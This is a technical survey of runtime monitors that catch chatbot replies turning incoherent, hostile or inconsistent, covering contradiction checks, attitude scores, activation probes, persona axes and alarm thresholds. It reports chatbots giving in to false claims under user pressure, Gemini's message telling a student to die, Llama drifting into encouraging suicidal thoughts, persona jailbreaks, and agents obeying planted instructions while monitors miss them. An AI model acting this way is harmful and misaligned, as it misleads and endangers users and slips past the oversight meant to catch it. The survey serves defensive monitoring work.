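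*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reviews the main datasets. Dialogue NLI pairs a speaker's utterances with a description of that speaker's persona. CI-ToD covers task-oriented conversations and tests replies against the user's query, the dialogue history and a knowledge base. CDConv, a Chinese dataset, comes closest to what a monitor needs because it distinguishes between contradictions within a sentence, contradictions with the dialogue history, and confusion about the speakers' roles.

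*VISTA* (2025) describes a program that at first checked each claim without seeing the full dialogue. Adding the dialogue raised its F1 by 61.2 points in one comparison, mainly because it found contradictions it had missed. Its F1 without the dialogue was therefore at most 38.8. Weaker models gained most from a list of the claims already made, so a monitor built on a small model should probably keep a running list.

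*Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.50 on self-contradictions and 0.61 on off-topic replies, but these scores deserve little weight because the test set is small, with only one example of some error types.

*SKG-Eval* (2026) reports that classifiers that compare sentence pairs often fail when only a number changes, when the contradiction uses quite different words, or when the conflicting evidence lies deep in a long conversation. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed dialogues to test judges, includes a subtler contradiction in which a chatbot calls something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". Missing this matters little for a monitor of abrupt turns, since few readers would find it jarring.

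False alarms are a bigger concern because the number of comparisons grows quickly. Checking a reply with ten claims against a history with fifty means comparing 500 pairs. If the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction for one pair in a thousand, and the errors are independent, 39% of good replies will raise at least one false alarm.

### Reversals under pressure

Chatbots often reverse themselves when users push back. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having a language model play a mistaken user who never gives in. The simulated user answers each reply with a new argument, choosing from 24 tactics such as emotional appeals, for up to 25 turns. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scores how firmly each reply holds the correct position, from 4 (firm) to 0 (collapse). A collapse means the chatbot asserts the false claim in its own voice, without conditions.

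In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and still held firmly to this at turn 9, but gave in at turn 12.

The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model collapsed. Each figure comes from 100 conversations.

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
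|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The columns on false facts include two to eight conversations per model in which the first answer already failed to state the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged its own replies, which may have biased its scores. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are more realistic.

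These figures cover reversals prompted by pressure from the user, so they do not measure abrupt incoherent turns. A reply that gives in to the user fits the latest message very well and would pass most coherence checks. But the figures suggest that a contradiction detector would find many real reversals in ordinary traffic that are neither gibberish nor faults in the usual sense.

The judge's record is encouraging. It found no collapses in the first five turns of GPT-5.6 Terra's 100 conversations about stereotypes (500 replies), so its false positive rate on such replies is probably below about 0.6%. A human annotator's labels matched the judge's on 88 of 100 turns, half of which the judge had labelled as collapses. However, Tang and colleagues gave the judge the correct position in advance. A monitor would have to rely on the chatbot's earlier answer, and that answer is sometimes wrong.

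The five-point scale would suit a monitor better than a yes-or-no label because it distinguishes an abrupt reversal (4, 4, 0) from a gradual retreat.

### Corrections and unexplained reversals

Some reversals are improvements. SycEval, a 2025 test, challenges chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. *FIGS* (2026) explains that SycEval counts a change as sycophancy whether the answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *PARROT* (2025) gives SycEval's overall rate as nearly 58%, and most of those changes were from wrong to right. An operator who blocked all of them would have blocked more improvements than mistakes.

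*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separately measures two kinds of change in a model's answers. *Unsupported yielding* is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user disagrees without giving evidence. *Rational updating* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when it receives evidence. In one example, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then switches to "poet" when the user asks if it is sure. In another, a model credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then switches to Max Bruch after reading a reference note.

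In tests of four small open models, average yielding ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama 3.2 3B. Average updating ranged from 54% to 64% when the evidence came in a reference note, but fell to between 40% and 56% when the same evidence came as the user's own opinion.

Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at accepting evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, such training reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure by 33 points, but also reduced how often it updated on evidence by about 50 points. A monitor that held back every reversal would likewise block changes justified by evidence, so it has to check what happened between the two positions.

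| Between the two positions | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a change | The user asks for a different slogan | Pass the reply |
| New evidence | A reference note names another composer | Pass the reply |
| Disagreement without evidence | The user asks, "Are you sure?" | Pass the reply but record possible sycophancy |
| Nothing relevant | The user asks a follow-up question | Hold the reply back |

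*SKG-Eval* handles the slogan case by removing the old slogan from the list of statements before checking for contradictions. The other cases are harder to automate. At its strongest level, SycEval's challenger cites a fabricated source, which a program that reads only the text can mistake for evidence. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tests what happens when someone withdraws part of the support for an answer. Whether the answer should change then depends on the remaining evidence. A monitor can fairly easily detect whether the conversation contains a reason for a reversal, but judging that reason may take as much knowledge as answering the original question.

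### Counting features in the Gemini message

Gemini's threat was a change in attitude, which none of these checks on positions would detect. The threat is internally consistent, and Gemini's earlier answers about ageing presumably made no claims about the student's worth for it to contradict. A simple count does show the change in attitude.

The message has 60 words. For comparison, here is an invented answer about retirement of the same length:

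"Many retirees live on a fixed income, so rising prices can strain their budgets. Housing and medical care are often their largest costs. Some work part-time, while others rely on savings or family support. If you need sources for your assignment, official statistics are a good place to start. Community programmes can reduce isolation and help older adults stay active."

| | Gemini's message | Retirement answer |
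|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 60 |
| Second-person pronouns | 11 | 2 |
| Negative evaluations of the reader | 8 | 0 |
| Imperatives | 1 | 1 |

The eight negative evaluations are "not special", "not important", "not needed", "a waste", "a burden", "a drain", "a blight" and "a stain". Gemini's message and the retirement answer each contain one imperative, "die" and "start" respectively, so the content of the imperatives separates the two texts but their number does not. The retirement answer also has negative words, such as "strain" and "isolation", but they describe circumstances rather than the reader.

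A simple attitude score is

*A* = 100 × (*P* − *N*) / *W*

where *P* and *N* are the numbers of positive and negative evaluations of the reader and *W* is the number of words. The retirement answer scores 0 and Gemini's message scores −13. If the chatbot's earlier homework answers also scored about 0, the drop is large and sudden. It would be visible by the end of the third sentence, after 22 words.

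The score also separates the threat from reassurance with the same grammar. "You are not alone, you are not weak, and you are not forgotten" has three positive evaluations in 13 words, so it scores +23. Gemini's sentence "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed" scores −23. A program that just looked words up in a list would get both wrong, because it would count "special" and "important" as praise and "alone" and "weak" as criticism. The evaluations have to come from a classifier that handles negation and identifies who is being criticised.

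### The case for a toxicity filter

A general toxicity filter, which estimates how abusive a text is, could do the same job more simply. It doesn't need the conversation history, and a message telling the reader to die is plainly abusive. According to CBS News, Google says that Gemini has safety filters against disrespectful and violent content, yet the message still reached the student. Without knowing whether those filters scored the message too low or never checked it, we can't conclude that an attitude score would have done better.

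An attitude score has an advantage when context matters. If a user asks for an insulting speech for a friend's birthday party, a toxicity filter may flag a good reply, while a score that took account of the request could let it through. A filter may well miss contempt in polite words, such as a chatbot writing "I have explained this twice. Most people manage." after several friendly replies. The attitude has plainly changed, although no word in the reply is abusive. A fair trial would set both programs to the same false positive rate and compare their recall on cases like these. Gemini's message would be a poor test, since both should catch it.

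### Forecasting hostility between people

Researchers have studied sudden hostility in human conversations for longer than in chatbot conversations. In a task called Conversations Gone Awry, a program reads an online discussion one comment at a time and raises an alarm if it predicts a personal attack. The discussions come from Wikipedia's talk pages and from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) notes that the datasets pair each derailed Wikipedia conversation with a civil one from the same talk page, so a program can't succeed just by learning which topics cause fights.

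*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) compared 13 models on the Reddit discussions. The best, Gemma2 9B, classified 71% of conversations correctly. It flagged 76% of those that ended in an attack, on average about four comments before the attack, but also flagged 34% of those that stayed civil.

Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, had nine volunteers try the same task. By their second round the volunteers were about as accurate as the model, with a false positive rate of 16% to the model's 36% on the same conversations. They caught 56% of attacks, fewer than the model did. They raised alarms at lower levels of tension (as estimated by the model) than the model did, but held off when the argument seemed likely to cool down.

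Kim and colleagues built a program that can wait in this way before flagging a conversation. When the estimated risk passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next comments. If at least eight of them would bring the risk back down, the program waits. The false positive rate fell from 34% to 27%, but recall also fell, from 76% to 68%, and accuracy stayed the same.

A runtime monitor has an easier task in one respect, because it can read the hostile message instead of having to predict it. Forecasting also depends on a build-up, and homework questions about ageing offered little of one. The more useful finding for a monitor is a list of phrases. Where the program kept its alarm, the next replies tended to contain accusations and judgements of character, such as "people like you" and "you sound like". Where it waited, they more often contained softeners such as "would argue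 that". Gemini's message also stands out for its heavy use of "you" and its criticism of the reader, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to one strange reply.

### Replies that pull a discussion off topic

*Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation* (Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts, 2026) describes a program for finding comments that divert a discussion to another subject. The program asks a language model to write several replies that one might expect to a comment, then compares the real reply with them. A large difference suggests derailment.

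News Arena's *Beat AI disinformation easily now* (2026) gives an example from the comments under BBC News videos. One person joked about how many foreign secretaries Britain gets through, and another replied by calling Volodymyr Zelensky a "little tyrant". The language model had suggested replies such as "One too many?" According to the article, the program identified derailing comments correctly about 77% of the time, roughly twice as well as systems based on the sentiment of individual words. The 77% figure could mean recall or overall accuracy, and the article gives no false positive rate.

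The study's abstract reports that the program "approaches the agreement between human annotators", which is a lower standard than it sounds. *Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse* (2025), by the same researchers, describes the labelling of 1,684 pairs of messages for 25 features, such as irony and personal attacks, and for derailment on a scale from 1 to 5. In a trial on 200 pairs, three annotators agreed 88% of the time on average. But many features are rare, which makes chance agreement likely, and only 14 of the variables scored above 0.4 on a measure that corrects for it. One person then labelled the final set. The 88% measures agreement between the annotators, not the later program's performance.

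Krykoniuk and colleagues also caution that their program relies on different cues than people do and that derailment can be benign. In an example from their earlier paper, one person commented under a video about Al Gore's predictions that they had all been wrong, and another replied, "He was right about manbearpig though." The reply looks like a non sequitur but is a joke about an episode of *South Park*. A chatbot that joined in with such a joke could trigger a false alarm.

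The researchers recommend filtering out the most extreme derailments, such as answering a remark about bananas with one about melting ice caps, because such comments are usually random and not manipulative. A chatbot operator, however, has the most reason to catch these replies. They may also be the easiest to detect, since many of them had none of the 25 features.

Comparing a chatbot's reply with expected ones would probably have caught Gemini's threat, which was unlike any sensible answer to a homework question. This method requires several extra replies for each one checked, though a small model could write them. That model, like the one used to measure surprisal, should not see the operator's instructions, in case someone has altered them.

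## Signals from inside the model

Coherence scores, judges and stance classifiers all work from the text of a reply. The company that runs a chatbot can also examine the model as it writes. To choose each token, the model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and turns them into a probability for every possible next token. Either the activations or the probabilities might reveal a fault before it shows in the text.

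### The model's own probabilities

The internal signal that requires the least extra computation is the probability the model assigned to each token it sent, because the server has already calculated it. A bad reply may show up as a run of low probabilities, depending on what went wrong.

Two of Anthropic's server faults from 2025 illustrate the difference. In a fault like the compiler error, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 according to InfoQ, the server can compute the right probabilities but choose the wrong token, so the misplaced words have low probabilities even in the server's own records. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, such as a Thai character in an English reply, so that character would have looked normal in the faulty server's records.

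OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's word salad in February 2024 mentions both wrongly chosen tokens and faulty arithmetic, so it is unclear which of these applies. A monitor that relied on ChatGPT's own probabilities might have missed the incoherent text. Rescoring the text with a healthy copy of the model on other hardware avoids this problem.

A healthy copy is less help when the hardware works and the model itself has moved into a strange mode, such as a hostile one. A working sampler draws token *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, so the expected surprisal at each step is

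*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy is the model's expected surprisal, and it measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. When surprisal stays well above entropy, the sampler is probably faulty. But a model that samples correctly from its own probabilities should show almost no gap between the two, even when it is writing something threatening.

The switch to a hostile reply may be improbable, but the words that follow are easier to predict. Once a model has written "You are not special, you are not", for example, "important" is a likely next word. If the first hostile token had a probability of 1 in 1,000, its surprisal would be 6.9 nats, which would add only about 0.09 to the average over a 75-token reply. A monitor could look for single peaks in surprisal instead, but ordinary replies also have them, for example at the start of an unusual name.

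No token probabilities have been published for Gemini's threat, so this argument can't be checked directly. Şenol's 100-turn dialogues give it some indirect support. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity between its repeated attempts at the same turn rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that keeps writing nearly the same wrong answer probably assigns that answer a high probability. However, Şenol did not collect token probabilities and lists entropy as a signal still to be tested. A system called ERGO already rebuilds the prompt when entropy jumps.

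The table sets out what one would expect in each case.

| Cause of the bad reply | Probability on the original server | Probability on a healthy copy |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler picks the wrong tokens | Low | Low |
| The server computes wrong probabilities | Possibly high | Low |
| Someone has altered the system prompt | High | High with the altered prompt, low without it |
| The model has moved into a strange mode | High after the first few tokens | High after the first few tokens |

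### Rescoring on a healthy copy

An operator can't check a reply by running the question again and comparing the two replies word for word, because tiny rounding differences can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model that always chose its most probable token still gave 80 different answers to one input over 1,000 runs. The paper's own method feeds the finished reply to a trusted copy of the model and checks it token by token.

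The method uses the way most serving software makes its random draws. The software adds a random number *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each token's score *z*ᵢ, then picks the token with the highest total. A trusted copy with the same random seed gets the same random numbers, so it should pick the same token. If the server sent token *c* but the trusted copy picks token *v*, the discrepancy is

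*δ* = (*z*ᵥ + *T* *g*ᵥ) − (*z*꜀ + *T* *g*꜀)

Suppose *T* is 1, three candidates have scores of 3, 1 and 0, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4. The totals are 3.2, 2.5 and 0.4, so the trusted copy picks the first candidate. If the server sent that token, *δ* is 0. If it sent the third, *δ* is 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8. Because both machines use the same random numbers, *δ* can distinguish an unlucky draw from a fault, which surprisal can't do.

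Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, with about a million tokens for each server configuration. Over 98% of tokens matched when the server was working correctly. For two of the models, the method detected large errors, such as a wrong seed or model weights rounded to 4 bits, after 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler errors took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They also simulated a bug that replaced 1% of sampled tokens with a random pick from the top candidates, which would affect about four tokens in a 400-token reply. On one model, plain average surprisal detected this bug better than the average *δ* did.

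Most of these faults are too mild for a user to notice. Word salad has wrong tokens in nearly every sentence, so detecting it should take far fewer tokens, though the experiments did not include it. Comparing activations is faster still. With a compressed record of the activations from both machines, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit rounding almost perfectly.

A model can read a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one. Rescoring every reply would therefore add roughly 20% to 33% to the machine time spent writing it, plus the time to reread the conversation. An operator searching for a faulty server could check a small sample instead, since a persistent fault damages many replies.

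### A topic label for every token

Activations also carry information about what the model is writing about. A small classifier that reads them is called a *probe*. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) describe TopicScope, a set of probes that label the topic of each token as the model writes it. They built it for two small open models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, in these steps:

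1. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote 10,000 pairs of questions and answers on seven business topics, such as healthcare, legal matters and customer service. Most answers covered several topics in turn, and the larger model marked where each began and ended.
2. Gemma read each pair, and the researchers recorded its activations at ten layers for every token.
3. A *sparse autoencoder* converted the activations at each layer into 16,384 features. This is a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, so that many of the features respond to a single recognisable concept. The researchers kept 150 features per layer, or 1,500 per token.
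4. A small network learned to predict each token's topic from the features of that token and the ones before it.
5. Gemma then wrote its own answers, and the same network labelled each new token without further training.

A probe trained on text the model reads also works on text it writes, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Apart from rounding, the activations are the same whether the model read the token or generated it. Researchers can therefore train the probe on easily obtained labelled text instead of waiting for the chatbot to produce incoherent turns.

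The best methods for choosing a fixed set of features gave F1 scores of 95% to 97% on text that Gemma read, averaged over the seven topics. Gemma's own answers had no labels, so Mallagundla and Patel measured the share of tokens that the probe assigned to a topic the user had asked about. That share was 90% to 98% with well-chosen features, but as low as 69% with features chosen only for their strength.

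Gemma's answers averaged about 1,240 tokens, so the remaining 2% to 10% amounts to 25 to 124 tokens in a typical answer. The probe labeled these with an unrequested topic, either because it was wrong or because Gemma had strayed. An alarm triggered by any single such label would go off constantly, so a monitor would have to wait for a long run of them. How quickly it could respond depends on how accurately the probe locates a change of topic, which the researchers did not test on Gemma's own text.

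TopicScope also has no label for "none of these". When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, the probe mostly classified them as general news. A monitor could instead look for a drop in the probe's confidence, but the AUC for separating insertions from real text this way ranged from 51% (barely better than guessing) to 92%, depending on the design. Grok's remarks about South Africa would be a hard case, since the probe might label both a question about a baseball player's salary and a passage about farm attacks as general news. The method is better suited to a chatbot with a narrow job, such as a telephone company's billing assistant that suddenly offers legal advice.

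TopicScope produces labels with each token, whereas most text-based topic filters judge a finished reply. Text filters that run during generation are often separate models with several billion parameters. For Gemma 3 4B, TopicScope's network and the part of the autoencoder it needs have at most about 7.4 million parameters, or 0.2% of the model's size, but a text monitor that compares sentence embeddings could also be small. Mallagundla and Patel measured no delays and ran no text filter on the same answers, so they haven't shown that TopicScope is faster or more accurate.

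A probe on the raw activations was about as accurate as one using the autoencoder, though several times larger. Operators whose models have no ready-made autoencoder could therefore use the raw activations and avoid the considerable work of training one.

### Directions that track a persona

Topic labels would not catch Gemini's threat, which stayed close to the subject of ageing. A measure of how the model is behaving might. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a measure in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and also as its normal self. They averaged the activations for each role, and defined the *Assistant Axis* as

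*v* = (average for the normal assistant) − (average over the roles)

A reply's position on this axis is *h* · *v*, where *h* is the reply's average activation and *v* is the axis direction, scaled to length 1. A high value means the model is acting as its usual assistant, and a low value means it has taken on another character.

To see how the position changes, the researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects, with another language model as the user. All three models stayed in the assistant range when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant persona drift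 within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself.

Lu and colleagues studied gradual drift, but one of their results could also help detect abrupt turns. An embedding of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A monitor could therefore predict a normal position from the user's message and flag a reply that lands far below it. A request for a pirate story would lower the prediction, so a reply in a pirate's voice would not be flagged, but the same reply to a homework question could be. No one appears to have tested this, and because a quarter to a half of the variation is unexplained, the monitor would have to allow a wide margin below the prediction.

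A model's distance from its assistant persona only partly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues put each model into a role, measured its position relative to the assistant, and then asked it a harmful question. Position had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

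The axis can also be used to correct a reply instead of blocking it. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position *τ* and raised any activation below it to that minimum. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 2, the program adds 3 units of *v*. The best settings cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that assign the model a character likely to break its rules) by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. The same *τ* would make a poor alarm because it was close to the average for normal assistant replies and would flag about half of them.

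### Geometric signals across turns

The path that a model's activations take from turn to turn may also contain warnings. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, recorded the activations *h*ₜ at the last token of each user message and calculated two quantities. *Temporal curvature* compares the direction of the latest step with that of the step before:

*κ*ₜ = cos(*h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁, *h*ₜ₋₁ − *h*ₜ₋₂)

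Suppose the activations had only two numbers and went from (0, 0) to (2, 1) to (4, 1). The steps are (2, 1) and (2, 0), so *κ* is 0.89 and the path is nearly straight. If the next point is (2, 2), the step is (−2, 1) and *κ* is −0.89, a sharp reversal. The *variance slope* measures whether the points spread out or bunch together as the conversation goes on. It is the slope of a line fitted to their total variance after each turn.

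The tests used three open models and covered mathematics, programming, and customer service for an airline and a shop. In all six pairings of task and model compared, failed conversations had a lower average curvature and a lower variance slope than successful ones. The differences in curvature were small, from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, and successful conversations usually had negative values too. The difference in variance slope was not statistically significant for the airline task. Averages this close suggest that a threshold on curvature alone would produce many errors, and the study does not report recall or a false positive rate for failed conversations.

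Liang and colleagues then used the signals to decide when the customer-service model should reason at length before acting. Average success rose from 24.1% to 39.6%, and the number of tokens fell by 11.2%. Much of the gain came from reasoning at length on the first two turns, which every version with a geometric trigger also did. Doing only that raised success to about 35%. The 39.6% figure also uses whichever of the two signals did better in each setting. The variance trigger fired when the slope was high, which is puzzling because failed conversations had lower slopes. The extra reasoning clearly helped, but these results are weak evidence that the signals identify the turn where a conversation goes wrong.

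The evidence is even weaker for abrupt incoherent turns. A failure in these tests was an unsuccessful task, such as a wrong booking, and the text itself might have read well. The measurement is taken before the model starts its reply, so it could in principle give an early warning, but it can't detect a fault that begins partway through. A user who changes the subject may well bend the path too.

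Activation geometry may help more after a first bad turn. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) treats a conversation as a chain of turns in which a given behaviour is present or absent, and reports that a behaviour tends to persist once it has appeared. Persistence was stronger in models whose activations with and without the behaviour were separated by a large angle, though this link weakened when the conversation moved between unrelated topics. An operator who catches a strange reply therefore has reason to watch the next few more closely, or to restart the chat without it in the history.

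### Comparison with reading the text

| Method | What it needs | Work for each new model | What a flag can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence score or text judge | The conversation and the reply | New thresholds | The passage that doesn't fit |
| Rescoring | A healthy copy of the model | New thresholds | The improbable tokens |
| TopicScope | Activations | New features and a new probe | The topic, the tokens and the features behind the label |
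| Assistant Axis | Activations | A new direction and threshold | A departure from the usual persona |
| Temporal curvature | Activations | A new choice of layer and threshold | A reversal between turns |

Access is the biggest practical difference. A business that builds its product on another company's chatbot usually receives only text, perhaps with some token probabilities, so it can't use activations. The chatbot's provider can use them, and so can anyone who runs an open model. Obtaining them takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them to generate its reply.

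Probes need reworking whenever the provider changes the model. The concepts they measure may carry over better than their numerical values. Lu and colleagues found that the main dimension along which roles differ was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 in how it ordered the roles, but they still had to compute its direction separately for each model. A text judge can still be used after the model changes, although its false positive rate may shift with the new model's style.

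Hardware faults can also make probes unreliable. If a server computes wrong activations, a probe on that server reads them and may flag a coherent turn or miss an incoherent one. A text monitor on a different machine still receives the same text the user would.

Flags based on text are generally easier to explain than flags based on the model's internal signals. An engineer can read the sentence that a judge quoted and decide within seconds whether the alarm was right. A TopicScope label such as "legal" in a billing chat is nearly as clear. With a curvature of −0.9, the engineer can only check the reply itself.

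## Turning scores into a decision while the reply streams

Before a monitor can act on a score, the operator has to decide how bad the score must be to raise an alarm, how often to compute it while the model writes, and what the monitor should do after an alarm. In the scores below, a low value means that the reply fits the conversation badly.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

The simplest rule raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. But normal scores differ between conversations. For example, embedding similarity tends to be low when the user's messages are as short as "Go on". A rule with a relative threshold instead raises an alarm when a score falls too far below the conversation's average so far. The invented scores below show how the two rules compare.

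| Conversation and new reply | Average so far | New score | Below 0.4? | More than 0.3 below average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed questions, reply veers off topic halfway | 0.85 | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| Terse messages, good reply | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| User changes the subject, good reply | 0.85 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| Detailed questions, gibberish reply | 0.85 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |

Each threshold alone raises one false alarm. Requiring both removes those false alarms and still catches the gibberish, but misses the reply that veers off topic.

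*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that combines a fixed threshold with a relative one. It checked 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months, looking for unannounced changes to the models. It reported a change only if its test statistic was above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above that service's own running average. Such a large margin makes sense because the monitor ran roughly half a million checks and some services varied a lot from hour to hour.

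Less evidence supports relative thresholds within a single conversation. In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala scored GPT replies for instability and subtracted each conversation's average. In 312 stretches just before a failure, the score was about 0.07 higher than earlier in the same conversation. This suggests a conversation can serve as its own baseline. However, the failures included unsupported claims and incomplete answers and made up 46% of turns in the main dataset, so most were not abrupt breaks.

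A fixed threshold is still worth keeping as a backstop for first replies and slow drift, which a relative threshold can't handle.

### Setting a threshold from clean examples

An operator could pick the threshold that did best in a small test, but its false positive rate might be higher on new traffic. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method that allows for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to the output of language models. For a chatbot, the steps would be:

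1. Collect *n* replies that people have judged to be good, from the kind of traffic the monitor will see.
2. Score each reply exactly as the monitor would. If the monitor checks a reply several times, keep the lowest score.
3. For each possible threshold, count the good replies that would raise an alarm. Call this number *F*.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (*F* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is the false positive rate the operator will accept.

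Suppose the operator allows no false alarms among the examples, so *F* is 0 and the threshold equals the lowest clean score. The next clean reply is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *n* + 1 replies, so the chance that it ranks last and raises an alarm is at most 1/(*n* + 1). To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, the operator needs at least 1,999 clean replies. With 9,999, the rule allows four false alarms among the examples, so a single odd reply no longer determines the threshold.

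This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. One particular sample of 1,999 may happen to contain no unusual replies, which would make the threshold too high. If scores have no ties, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 0.05% is 0.9995¹⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. An operator who wants to be confident about the actual threshold needs a larger sample. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum as

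*m* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

where *α* is the acceptable false positive rate and *δ* is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For 0.05% with 95% confidence, *m* is 5,990.

The examples also have to be independent. Turns in the same chat resemble each other, so two thousand turns from fifty long chats provide much less evidence than two thousand turns each from a different chat. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use websites, had only 23 independent clean cases. Even a 10% limit needs 29, so the monitor set no threshold.

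Someone has to check the clean examples for bad turns. If one turn in a thousand is bad, an unchecked sample of 1,999 will contain about two bad turns, probably with the lowest scores. The threshold would then be so low that the monitor would catch almost nothing. When *F* is 0, the checker only needs to read replies from the lowest score up, removing bad ones until they reach a good one.

False alarms also become more likely when the monitor checks the same reply repeatedly. Gao notes that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks. Step 2 accounts for this by keeping each reply's lowest score, so the guarantee covers the whole reply.

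The method assumes that future good replies and the examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this is hard to justify in live use because users adapt to earlier replies and updates change the model. In Gao's results on a test of agents that read planted malicious instructions, two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate instead produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

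Calibrating a threshold on clean turns limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee any level of recall. Another of Gao's monitors had an AUC of 92% on the same test, but with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions.

Schirmer and colleagues show that the same calculation can limit missed detections if the examples are bad turns. Nineteen examples would be enough to keep the average miss rate at 5%, but they would have to resemble future faults. Examples of Grok's gibberish would be little help in predicting how a hostile reply would score.

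### The latest score or the whole history

A monitor that scores a reply repeatedly could use the whole series of scores instead of just the latest one, as a system called e-valuator does. After each step, e-valuator estimates how many times more probable the scores so far would be for a failed output than for a successful one. In its basic form, with a 5% limit on false alarms, it raises an alarm when that ratio reaches 20.

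Schirmer and colleagues compared e-valuator with the CRC Monitor, a much simpler program that raises an alarm as soon as the latest score falls below a conformal threshold. Both used the same scores from a separate checking model. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives the results at a permitted false positive rate of 20%. The table shows the percentage of bad outputs caught and how much of the output had appeared, on average, when the alarm came.

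| Test | CRC Monitor: caught | e-valuator: caught | CRC Monitor: alarm after | e-valuator: alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful single replies | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Conversations with people trying to provoke harm | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple rule did about as well in three of the four tests and often gave an earlier alarm. It did much worse on the long conversations, where the checking model had not been trained for that kind of detection and evidence may have built up over several turns. Evidence of an abrupt incoherent turn doesn't build up this way, so the latest score should contain most of it. For gradual drift, using the earlier scores too is probably worth the extra work.

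A 20% false positive rate is far too high for a chatbot, and the ranking could differ at 0.05%. Score quality also mattered more than the rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the checking model with the writing model's own token probabilities, recall on the mathematics fell from over 90% to about 50% at a 30% limit. Mathematical errors are often fluent, so recall might fall less for word salad.

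### Detecting a fault across many conversations

To spot a fault across all traffic, an operator has to notice a small, lasting rise in the number of alarms. Engineers have long used a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, for this kind of problem in factories. Xie, who recommends monitoring deployed language models for such changes, traces the approach to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The rule keeps a running total:

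*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *k*)

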